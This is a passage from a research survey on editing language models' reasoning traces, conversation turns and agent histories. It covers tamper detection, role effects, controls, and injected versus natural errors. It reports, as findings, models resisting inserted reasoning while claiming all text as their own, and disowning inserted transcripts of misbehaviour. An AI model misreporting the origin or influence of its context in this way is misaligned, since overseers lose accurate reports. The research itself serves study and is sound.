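An accuracy of 55% means that the model answers "modified" ten percentage points more often for altered traces than for unaltered ones. The two rates could be 10% and 0%, or 60% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates of 9% and 35%, with no false positives, correspond to accuracies of about 55% and 68%. The lower figure is close to what Napa and colleagues call very modest, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

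Cetoli replaced every "the" with an unrelated word and didn't ask the models about the change. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but almost never said it had been switched. Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The panel of AI judges read only altered replies, so the false-positive rate is unknown, though a model would rarely have reason to remark on a strange word in an unaltered reply.

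Models also rarely mention edits in ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in existing conversations and tested 14 models. When asked to estimate the probability of tampering, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a replaced turn a higher probability than an original one about 80% of the time. But when models were simply asked to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pointed out the replacement, and they did so rarely.

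| Experiment | Edit | Question put to the model | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Text arguing against the model's preference | Whether any earlier text was not its own | 9% to 35% | 0% |
| Napa and colleagues, four open-weight models | Deleted, replaced or inserted reasoning | Whether someone had modified the trace, after a warning | Accuracy slightly above 50% | Included in accuracy |
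| Cetoli, 19 open-weight models | Every "the" replaced | None | 1% to 46% remarked on the word; under 0.1% stated a substitution | Not measured |

### Why the detection rates differ

Models find the most obvious edits most easily. Napa and colleagues told models that a trace contained an inserted sentence and asked them to locate it. On a set of difficult exam questions, the models found an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they located deleted or paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time. When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, their accuracy at telling altered traces from unaltered ones fell well below chance. Most token edits in studies of reasoning are relevant to the problem, so the rainforest result probably overstates how often models would notice them.

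Models can sometimes infer an edit from a break in a pattern. Napa and colleagues deleted the discussion of option H from a trace about a question with options A to I. Kimi K2.5 found the gap because the reasoning went straight from G to I. It found a paraphrased step elsewhere because every other step used the phrase "This means". Neither inference requires the model to recognize its own writing. The models were about as good at detecting changes in other models' traces as in their own, which suggests they were detecting oddities in general.

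Some of the cues have nothing to do with the edit's content. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation software had inserted hidden formatting tags into messages by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning the text, and removing them changed the results substantially. When judging records of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim the successful ones as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the records, including most of its own successful work.

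A high detection rate can be misleading without a control group. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted transcripts in which an AI agent had begun to do something seriously wrong. It might have recognized that the text wasn't its own, or it might have disowned any transcript that showed it behaving badly. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues would have needed transcripts of the model misbehaving on its own, which are hard to obtain. The preference questions avoid this problem because liking blockbuster games isn't objectionable.

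Differences between models may also matter, but the experiments don't isolate them. Napa and colleagues studied open-weight models and expected proprietary ones to do better. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were generally the best at detecting replaced turns. But in the experiment on altered reasoning, Claude wrote its reasoning in a visible block, which may differ from the hidden reasoning it normally uses.

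### Changes in the model's predictions

An edit can affect a model's predictions even when the model's output doesn't mention it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. They had five models answer the same 20 questions and then ran each model over all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama-3.1-70B, the assistant-trained version showed this pattern, but the base version, which had learned only to predict text, did not.

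The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion. In the OLMo-3 family, it first appeared after training on example responses, even though the model had not written those responses itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only the assistant's side of conversations may be enough to produce it.

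Part of the explanation is surprise, or how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. When a token was more surprising than expected, the entropy of the next prediction tended to rise. The researchers also found an internal representation of surprise. When they adjusted it directly, entropy rose or fell accordingly.

Words that a model wrote in reply to one prompt can be off-policy after another, and prefilling them there can raise the entropy of the text that follows. When asked to think of a food, the assistant version of Llama usually settled on one before it wrote anything. The researchers made its answer begin with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the request to think of a food than after the request to describe haggis.

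This matters for token edits because a rise in entropy makes later text more variable. If a researcher inserts a sentence from another model and the answers become less consistent, the cause may be that the sentence was unexpected, rather than its content.

In Cetoli's tests, surprise over the eight tokens after a swapped "the" was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than for the average token of an unaltered answer. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, which is harder to predict than many other words even without a swap. Cetoli chose this simpler baseline for speed and notes that a more thorough test would continue the unaltered text from the point of each swap.

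The size of the rise in surprise is a poor predictor of whether a model will comment on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but commented in only 13% of replies. Mistral-Small-24B had the next largest and commented in 3%. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, in 46% of replies, with a rise of only 0.18 nats.

### Resisting an edit without reporting it

A model can also reject an inserted claim without reporting that someone inserted it. Wang and colleagues counted a response as resistant if its final position didn't match the inserted argument. When they altered Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning to favor the option it didn't prefer, it returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. In about half of those cases, it said afterwards that all of the text was its own. In another 11% of cases, it disowned the text but went along with the argument. Across all models and types of insertion,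 the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

Detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were not consistently more resistant. Whether the text argued for or against the model's usual preference had a large effect on resistance in all eight models and a smaller effect on detection.

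That large effect mainly shows that models tend to return to their usual answers. Researchers had selected questions on which the model always gave the same answer, so an insertion that supported this answer gave the model almost nothing to resist. Models can return to their usual answers without recognizing an insertion, because the question is still in the prompt and still favors the same answer. In the arithmetic trace, a model may likewise change 38 back to 36 because 12 x 3 is still in the question, without detecting the edit.

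Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence that explicit detection uses a separate mechanism. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. For five topics on which the model reliably noticed a prefill, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's question with those of a question that matched the prefill, for example replacing "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

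The replacement worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. The model therefore seems to wait until it has to report before comparing the answer with what the question led it to plan. For all eight topics tested, the reverse intervention made the model disown answers it had written freely, at least at some points of intervention. Adding back only the part of the change related to surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while adding back the rest reproduced the full effect.

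An experiment on Claude Opus 4.1 gives similar evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefilled the model's response with an out-of-place word, "bread", and the model called it an accident when asked. When Lindsey repeated the test after adding a representation of bread to the model's activations before the response, the model accepted the word as intended. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable, and the experiment used a conspicuous word, so it doesn't show that models check a subtle change in a long trace against their earlier activations.

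If a model doesn't mention an edit, that is only weak evidence that the edit didn't affect it. The model may never have compared the edited text with what it would have written, because nobody prompted it to. To find out whether an edit had side effects, researchers need to examine the continuation and the token probabilities as well as the model's reports.

### When the edit changes how the model computes

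An edit may also change the mechanism a researcher is trying to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, using gpt-oss-20B on sums of two three-digit numbers. Their traces add one digit at a time, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641, which follows from the edit, or 541, the original result.

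The model followed such edits 39.3% of the time on average across five steps of the trace, and 21.1% of the time at the step in the example. A simple interpretation would be that the model usually works out this sum without using the number written just before it.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model uses the number in ordinary runs but relies on it less when the number is wrong. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 unedited problems and forced it to use them on the edited traces. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time. It did so only 14.7% of the time when they forced attention patterns from edited problems, so forcing a pattern doesn't by itself explain the increase.

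Kang and colleagues also replaced the network's activations at the edited number instead of changing the text. The model mostly followed changes made in layers 5 to 19, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer in place. The researchers suggest that the early layers register the problem, which lets the network shift its attention before it computes the sum. By the last layers, the answer may already be settled.

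On this account, the ordinary text edit greatly understates how much the model depends on its written steps. The attention experiment supports that for this step, but most other steps showed weaker versions of the pattern, and three-digit addition is easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Forcing attention from one run onto another also creates a combination that doesn't occur in ordinary generation, which might make the model use the edited number more than it normally uses the correct one.

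The model could shift its attention without recognizing that the trace was edited. The edited trace reads "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =", so the correct number still appears just before the wrong one. Attending to the 511 would be a sensible response to any contradiction, including one the model wrote itself. The finding therefore partly reflects the correct copy left next to the edit.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite in their puzzles, where text edits changed the answer more often than internal edits did. Their prompt contained invented facts that supported the new value, and they deleted the text after the edit. In the addition problems, both the question and the preceding line contradicted the new value. Text edits may therefore overstate a model's dependence on a step when the context supports the new value and understate it when the context contradicts it.

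## Separating the intended change from everything else an edit changes

In the arithmetic trace, changing 36 to 38 introduces a contradiction as well as a wrong product. Longer edits change even more. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether doubt makes a model recheck its work, and inserts "Wait, a colleague thinks this product is wrong". The sentence expresses doubt, but it also lengthens the trace, separates the product from the next step, brings in another person's opinion and conflicts with the equation before it. If the model then recomputes the product, any of these changes could be the reason.

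### Several versions of one treatment

A researcher can insert "a wrong product" as 37, 38 or 360, in digits or in words, and the model may react differently to each. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, connect this to a known problem in causal inference. They call every such edit a compound treatment, because it bundles the variable of interest with a particular wording. The variable has a single well-defined effect only if all versions of the edit produce the same outcome, a condition known as treatment variation irrelevance. If $Y(k)$ is the outcome under version $k$, the condition is

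$$Y(k) = Y(k') \quad \text{for all versions } k \text{ and } k'$$

When the condition fails, a researcher can respond in three ways:

- Specify the edit more narrowly, until the versions that remain have the same effect. "Replace 36 with 38 in this line" is narrower than "make the product wrong", but the result applies only to that replacement.
- Make the change in several ways and show that the effect is stable.
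- Estimate an average effect over the versions.

The average error rate across versions of an edit depends on how much weight each version gets. Suppose that inserting the wrong product 37 leads to a wrong answer 80% of the time, while inserting 360 does so 10% of the time because the model detects the error. With equal weights the average is 45%, but if 37 makes up 90% of the edits, it is 73%. To learn about a model's ordinary errors, a researcher would weight each wrong product by how often the model writes it.

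Even when an edit is narrow, the researcher knows exactly which tokens changed but not how the change affected the way the model processed the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the average effect of their edits and test whether it exceeds the effect of rewording the text without changing its meaning.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed the answer on 14.1%. The difference was well within chance, so the 14.9% is little evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant, but most of the 7.4% would probably have appeared with any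 small rewording.

The paraphrases have to change about the same share of tokens as the edit. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one triage question 6% of the time when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in patient descriptions, and 14% of the time when they reworded 60%. They therefore had a model write each paraphrase to nearly match the edit in the share of tokens changed.

Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed the MedPerturb benchmark, whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models' triage decisions. They tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions, swapping or removing gender words or making the language more uncertain or more colorful. Only 5 of the 120 comparisons between these edits and the paraphrases were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all 5 involved colorful language and the smaller model.

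Weaker controls would have suggested more effects. When the control was a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", uncertain language also had significant effects, but the uncertain-language edits changed many more tokens than the fixed sentence did. When the control was repeated sampling from unedited prompts, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effects of paraphrasing.

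The comparison can still detect real effects. As a check, Yang and colleagues swapped gender words and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. They also asked Qwen3 models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of that size to change its answer.

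The biographies also show why researchers should record the direction of a change. Suppose a paraphrase changes seven answers in 100 from yes to no and seven from no to yes, while a gender swap changes 14 from yes to no. Both change 14% of the answers, but only the gender swap lowers the number of yes answers. The MedPerturb reanalysis used five measures, none of which distinguishes these cases, so its mostly null results don't rule out a directional effect.

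A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, especially in a medical description, where small differences in emphasis can matter. Such changes make the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from rewording, not as proof that the edit has no effect.

### What neutral text controls for

Many edits add text, so their controls need to add text too. But even text without useful content can have large effects. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B one short record at a time for 400 steps. For each record, the model wrote how many it had received so far, along with a code and the sum of two numbers. Without added text, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant prose and codes before each record, the model miscounted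 in all 20 runs, and again in all 20 on a second machine. The inserted text had no clear effect on errors in the codes and sums, although an increase of up to 62% in those errors remains possible.

A list of codes that the model had already seen also broke the count in every run. The list was relevant to another part of the task, recognizing repeated codes. It was shorter than the irrelevant text, yet the first counting error typically came at step 18 instead of step 114. A draft of the paper concluded that the text's content was responsible. To test this, Serval replaced the codes with ones that never appeared in the task, keeping the heading, layout and number of codes the same. The count failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list, at about the same point. Serval withdrew the conclusion, although the new comparison was too imprecise to show that the two lists were equally harmful.

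Serval also tested whether a reminder could prevent wrong counts. With the irrelevant text alone, 37% of the model's lines contained a wrong count. Adding "last valid counter = N", with the correct number, before each record reduced this to zero. Adding neutral text of the same length, made up of "no tracking information" and a row of dots, gave 43%, which was not distinguishable from 37%. The extra length therefore doesn't explain why the reminder worked. But as Serval points out, the reminder also has different wording from the neutral text and reads more like an instruction. The neutral text isn't meaningless either, since "no tracking information" means that no count is available.

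Even a note designed to contain nothing useful can change a result. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) added notes to the histories of software agents. Their neutral note stated that it contained no guidance or details of earlier steps. It had no detectable effect on one benchmark, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 percentage points on another. Researchers should therefore compare the neutral version with both the unedited text and the version containing the intended edit.

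| Control | What it accounts for | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling again from the unedited text | Sampling noise | Every effect of changing the text |
| A paraphrase of the same size | General sensitivity to rewording | Differences in meaning, consistency and apparent author |
| Irrelevant text of the same length and layout | Added length, form and position | Any distraction caused by its content |
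| A content-free note in the same role and place | The addition of a message | Differences in information, tone and apparent author |

### The same error under different roles

Chat models receive text with role markers that show whether it came from the user, the model itself, a tool or the system. Moving an error from one role to another can change the model's response even when the error's wording stays the same.

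Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The table shows how often 14 open-weight models without reasoning training reached the correct answer, on average:

| Source of the errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
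| Grade-school math with inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Math solutions with errors made by a model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarizes the difference as a blind spot:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

For grade-school math, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The average over all models and question sets was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, while reasoning models had small or negative ones. The models could often correct these errors, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures.

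It is less clear that apparent authorship explains these differences. When the user's message contains the error, the model starts a new reply and can respond to the whole message. When its own reply contains the error, the model continues from a sentence such as "The answer is 3", after which it would often stop. Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because the role and the position in the conversation always change together. Adding "Wait" closes most of the gap even though the error still appears to be the model's own. The word may prompt the model to reconsider, but it also keeps the reply from ending right after the error.

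Tsui also changed the role signal inside the network by subtracting the average difference in activations between the two conditions as the model processed the last token of the error. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. The difference in activations includes the change of position as well as the change of role, so this test cannot separate the two effects either.

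Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, kept the position more nearly constant. They left a wrong claim, such as "5 x 16 = 96", in the model's reasoning, and in some conditions added an identical copy under another role. A user message then asked the model to check its reasoning. They used 30 problems for each model, all of which it had failed to correct without this request, and counted how often it explicitly rejected the claim. These are the results for math:

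| Second copy of the claim | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| User message | 43.3% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Calculator output | 43.3% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| System message, tagged "memory" | 70.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

At least one role raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition explains little of the increase. When Chen and colleagues put the second copy inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate was only 23.3%.

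Chen and colleagues conclude that the role label largely determines whether a model flags an error, but their further tests with Qwen suggest that the label's wording matters too. Qwen flagged the error 33.3% of the time when the claim was in plain brackets with no role attached, and 40.0% when it was in a meaningless tag. In a system message, the rate was 30.0% with a nonsense tag and 70.0% with the "memory" tag. The system role alone therefore added nothing beyond the effect of visibly separating the claim from the surrounding text. Even though the claim stayed the same, relabeling it changed both the role and the wording of the label.

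The measured effect of the role also depends on which outcome researchers choose. Most models rejected the claim more often, but the two models whose final answers Chen and colleagues checked didn't solve significantly more problems. With the "memory" copy, Qwen's final accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, and Llama's fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a difference that could be chance with 30 problems. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so counting only explicit corrections would show a large effect of the role that isn't clear in final accuracy.

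In the baselines of 70% and 76.7%, the error was in the model's own reasoning, yet the model usually recovered when prompted in a new message to check. Much of Tsui's gap may therefore come from the model having a new turn in which to respond, though this comparison is only suggestive because the problems and procedures differ.

Chen and colleagues selected problems where models had failed to self-correct, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. The size of the effect also depends on how the request to check is worded. With one of five wordings, the "memory" copy raised Qwen's rate by 6.7 percentage points instead of 53.3.

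### When the text changes but the world does not

An agent's actions have effects outside its text. If an agent books the wrong restaurant and a researcher edits its history to show the right one, the booking is still wrong, so the edit changes the value in the text and also makes the text disagree with the world. Pakhomov and colleagues call the agent's history the "record" and the replies from its tools "receipts". They varied the record and the world separately by saving an agent's exact state partway through a task and having another model continue from it.

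In their first experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues kept the world fixed. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills the empty slots of a plan, such as the meals for a week, by looking up the right value for each. They took 319 states in which the agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from four versions of each state's record for up to 24 more steps. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unsolved slots that held the correct value at the end.

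| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note with the correct value | 65.8% |
| Edited to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The correct value appears in both of the last two records, but the note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over the neutral note, while the false history lowered it by 6.4 points below the unedited record. Pakhomov and colleagues had chosen the difference between these effects as their main measure in advance:

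$$D = (65.8 - 50.6) - (43.7 - 50.1) = 21.6$$

Its 95% confidence interval runs from 18.2 to 25.1 points. If the models had just copied the value they saw, the false history should have done better than the unedited record, which showed the wrong value.

A model may use the record to determine what work remains, so it doesn't return to a slot that appears finished. This could explain only part of the loss, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points came from slots that the edit didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for those 4.1 points. The gain from the truthful note is easier to explain, since 11.6 of its 15.2 points came from the slot it named. In separate runs, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, while a note that pointed out the error without correcting it had no detectable effect.

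The note and the false history differ in more than truth, so the 21.6-point difference can't be attributed to truth alone. The note comes in a user message at the end of the record, leaves the wrong value visible and makes clear that work remains. The false history appears as the agent's own earlier action, hides the wrong value and implies that the slot is finished. If models respond more readily to errors that appear under the user's role, as in the experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues, that alone would give the note an advantage. Pakhomov and colleagues call this their most serious limitation. They propose adding a false note and a truthful edit of the agent's original action, which would separate the effect of truth from the effect of how the model receives the information.

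### Crossing the record with the world

The other main experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had successfully changed an app's database. They either kept the original success receipt or replaced it with an error message, and restored the database to its state either before or after the change. This gave four combinations for each of 65 families of tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination twice, for 1,040 runs in total. The table shows how often they completed the whole task:

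| | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure receipt | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered the success rate by 16.9 points when the change was absent and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present. A researcher who tested only one state of the database would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested only the other. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

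$$I = (48.85 - 38.46) - (28.46 - 45.38) = 27.31$$

The effect's 97.5% confidence interval is wide (14.2 to 41.5 points) but excludes zero. When the receipt was true, the success rate was nearly the same whether the change was present (48.8%) or absent (45.4%), so most of the damage came from the mismatch between the receipt and the database.

The mismatch may have caused some failures by leading models to repeat actions that had already worked. In the 40 task families where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. But the models must often have found out what the database contained rather than relying only on receipts. After a success receipt, they repeated the original request in 53% of runs when the change was missing but in only 10% when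 it was there.

Pakhomov and colleagues later tested six more models. The interaction was positive in six of the eight models at the 97.5% confidence level and in seven at the 95% level, with no clear result for GPT-4o mini. In a similar experiment on the AgentCE-Bench states, the interaction was much smaller, at 3.9 points. Editing the record to hide the error lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the wrong value remained in the world. When they also corrected the world, the drop was 1.6 points, indistinguishable from zero.

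The AppWorld receipts are also compound treatments. The failure receipt included a statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's ordinary confirmation and sometimes included details such as an email's ID. These differences may explain part of the interaction, and Pakhomov and colleagues recommend repeating the test with receipts matched for content.

The paper lists several other limits. In the AgentCE-Bench experiment, 71% of runs used all 24 steps, and the share varied between the four records, but the truthful note already had an advantage after six steps, when nearly all runs were still going. Apart from GPT-5.5 on AppWorld, every model continued a history that another model had written. Two of the planned analysis programs never ran, so the team rewrote the analyses and checked them with second implementations. The researchers also chose the states and wrote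 the edits themselves, so the results don't show how often records and worlds conflict in ordinary use, or how well a system that summarizes or repairs an agent's whole history would perform.

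## Injected errors compared with errors the model makes itself

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the mistake and where to put it. Such mistakes are called injected errors, and those the model makes in ordinary sampling are called natural errors. Natural errors cause the failures that occur in use, so it matters whether injected errors have the same effects. Studying natural errors by comparing a model's faulty traces with its sound ones introduces its own bias, though it may look more direct than injecting errors.

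### Confounding by difficulty

The bias comes from difficulty, as in the earlier example with 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems. There the error did equal harm on both kinds of problem. Suppose instead that it does more harm on hard ones, and that a model attempts 50 easy and 50 hard problems once each, with these invented rates:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error at a certain step | 5% | 45% |
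| Success after a sound step | 95% | 50% |
| Success after an error | 80% | 20% |
| Effect of the error | 15 points | 30 points |

On average, 2.5 easy traces and 22.5 hard ones contain the error. Of these 25 traces, 26% succeed, compared with 78.5% of the 75 traces without it. The raw gap of 52.5 percentage points is far larger than the error's effect within either the easy or the hard group.

Injecting the error into every trace gives the average effect over all 100 problems, which is 22.5 points. This number has no bias from difficulty, but it describes an error that is equally common on easy and hard problems. Since 90% of the natural errors fall on hard problems, their average effect is

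$$0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28.5$$

Statisticians call this the average effect on the treated. The other 24 points of the raw gap arise because the 25 faulty traces come from harder problems. Without errors, those problems would have a success rate of 54.5%, compared with 78.5% for the sound traces.

Researchers often inject errors only into traces that ended correctly, which moves the estimate further from 28.5 points. In the example, injecting an error into the sound traces that succeed has an average effect of 18.5 points, and 77% of those traces are on easy problems.

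Sorting the problems by difficulty would fully resolve the issue in this example, because it treats all traces within a group as alike. Real traces differ even on the same problem. A model may have misread a quantity or chosen an awkward method well before the error that a researcher finds. An injected error can therefore differ from a natural one in its position, its value and the text before it.

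### What recovery depends on

Experiments on older models show that all three matter. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for math word problems. They changed a number, deleted everything after it and let the same model continue. They counted a model as having recovered if it still reached the right answer.

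On GSM8K, adding 101 rather than 1 to the result of a calculation raised recovery from 79% to 98% for GPT-4, from 68% to 90% for Claude, and from 32% to 79% for Llama. A researcher who injects conspicuous errors will therefore see more recovery than one who injects subtle ones.

One experiment tested how an error's location affects recovery by comparing three kinds of error in GPT-4's GSM8K solutions. GPT-4 recovered in 95% of cases when the error changed a number that still appeared correctly elsewhere in the question or solution, and in 79% when the error changed the first appearance of a newly calculated value. When the wrong value appeared twice, recovery fell to 26%.

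Recovery also depended on the text before the error. Replacing ten characters of that text with random ones left the mathematics intact but raised recovery in all three models, from about 70% to 99% for Claude on GSM8K. Yee and colleagues had expected this because they thought a model is more likely to treat something as a mistake when the text already looks faulty.

Models also differ in how they recover, which recovery rates don't measure. With small errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 visibly corrected or recalculated the value in 51% of all cases, while Claude did so in 3%. In most of Claude's recoveries, the text didn't show how it had found the right value.

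Yee and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 makes such errors by itself. Among 74 natural faulty solutions, only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through to later steps. This count probably understates how often GPT-4 miscalculates, because the model may have corrected many other calculation errors before they spread. If it recovered from natural errors about as often as from injected ones, 7 uncorrected errors would imply about 30 in total. But most of the 74 solutions went wrong in some other way, and an experiment on altered numbers provides little information about those failures.

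### Early and late errors

Two later experiments gave conflicting results on whether early or late errors do more harm. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, altered a number or reversed an operator in GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. In four-step solutions, a wrong number at the second step lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 29.6 at the third and 51.7 at the fourth. They conclude that models become committed to their reasoning and lose the ability to correct it.

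The paper's appendix gives quite different results for wrong numbers, with drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at the second, third and fourth steps, so position has almost no effect there. Even if the first set of numbers is right, a simpler explanation than commitment is that a model has little opportunity to notice an error in the last step, because it only has to state its answer afterwards. Zhang and colleagues designed their errors to imitate the model's spontaneous mistakes, but they don't report a test of how closely the two match.

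*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested nine reasoning models and found that most edits to their reasoning did very little harm, though earlier edits did more than later ones. In one condition, Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, wrote a faulty next step, and the reasoning model continued from there. Each model made eight attempts per edited trace, and the main measure counts a trace as robust if at least five succeed. Most models scored close to the maximum on this measure. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

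These models write long traces and can extend them after an edit. An edit 90% of the way through such a trace therefore leaves much more room for recovery than an edit to the last line of a four-step solution. The choice of problems also favors recovery, because the math test used 600 competition problems that all nine models had solved and so left out the problems on which natural errors are most common. In the invented example, this corresponds to testing only the easy problems and finding an effect of 15 points.

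The same experiment includes a control in which Qwen2.5-32B wrote a correct next step instead of a faulty one. For eight of the nine models, the faulty step lengthened the trace by 3 to 18 percentage points more than the correct step did, relative to the original length. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces grew by about 390% after a faulty step and about 404% after a correct one, so the mistake itself can't explain the increase.

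Expressions of doubt became more common just after most edits and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. When the edit was a faulty step, adding the word "Wait" after it raised the robust share by less than one point, apparently because the models needed no extra prompt to reconsider. When the edit was the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic, adding "Wait" raised the share by 7 to 21 points.

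### When synthetic errors match the natural ones

A natural response to these problems is to inject errors that closely resemble the model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this as a way to train models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. The idea came from robotics, where engineers had found that a driving system trained only on correct examples drifted toward the edge of its lane. They solved the problem by showing the system artificially shifted camera views during training and teaching it to steer back.

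Wu and colleagues used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers step by step, and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles by filling only cells with exactly one possible number. For each model and task, they trained one version on clean solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four synthetic errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training taught the model to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

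The synthetic errors were based on mistakes made by models trained on clean solutions. In multiplication, half of the synthetic errors in addition steps were missing or extra carries. The others changed one or two digits or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half of the errors were invalid moves, and half were moves in cells that still had more than one possible number.

They then tested how well the multiplication errors covered the natural ones. For each model, they collected 100 traces in which the clean-trained version had made a calculation error, and cut each trace just before the first error. There they generated 10,000 synthetic candidates and checked whether any matched the natural error token for token. At least one did in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. In 70% of the Qwen traces, the injector gave the exact natural error a probability above 15%, so finding a match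 did not require thousands of candidates.

The training nevertheless improved accuracy only a little. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than five percentage points, and Sudoku accuracy rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

Wu and colleagues gave the error-trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were synthetic, and others were natural, meaning that the clean-trained version of the same model had made them. On multiplication, Qwen recognized 100% of the synthetic errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the synthetic errors and only 40% of the natural ones. Gemma recognized 83% of the synthetic errors on multiplication and 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% and 8%, respectively. After stating that a step was wrong, the models often wrote the same step again. Sampling with more randomness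 made little difference.

### Why near-complete coverage was not enough

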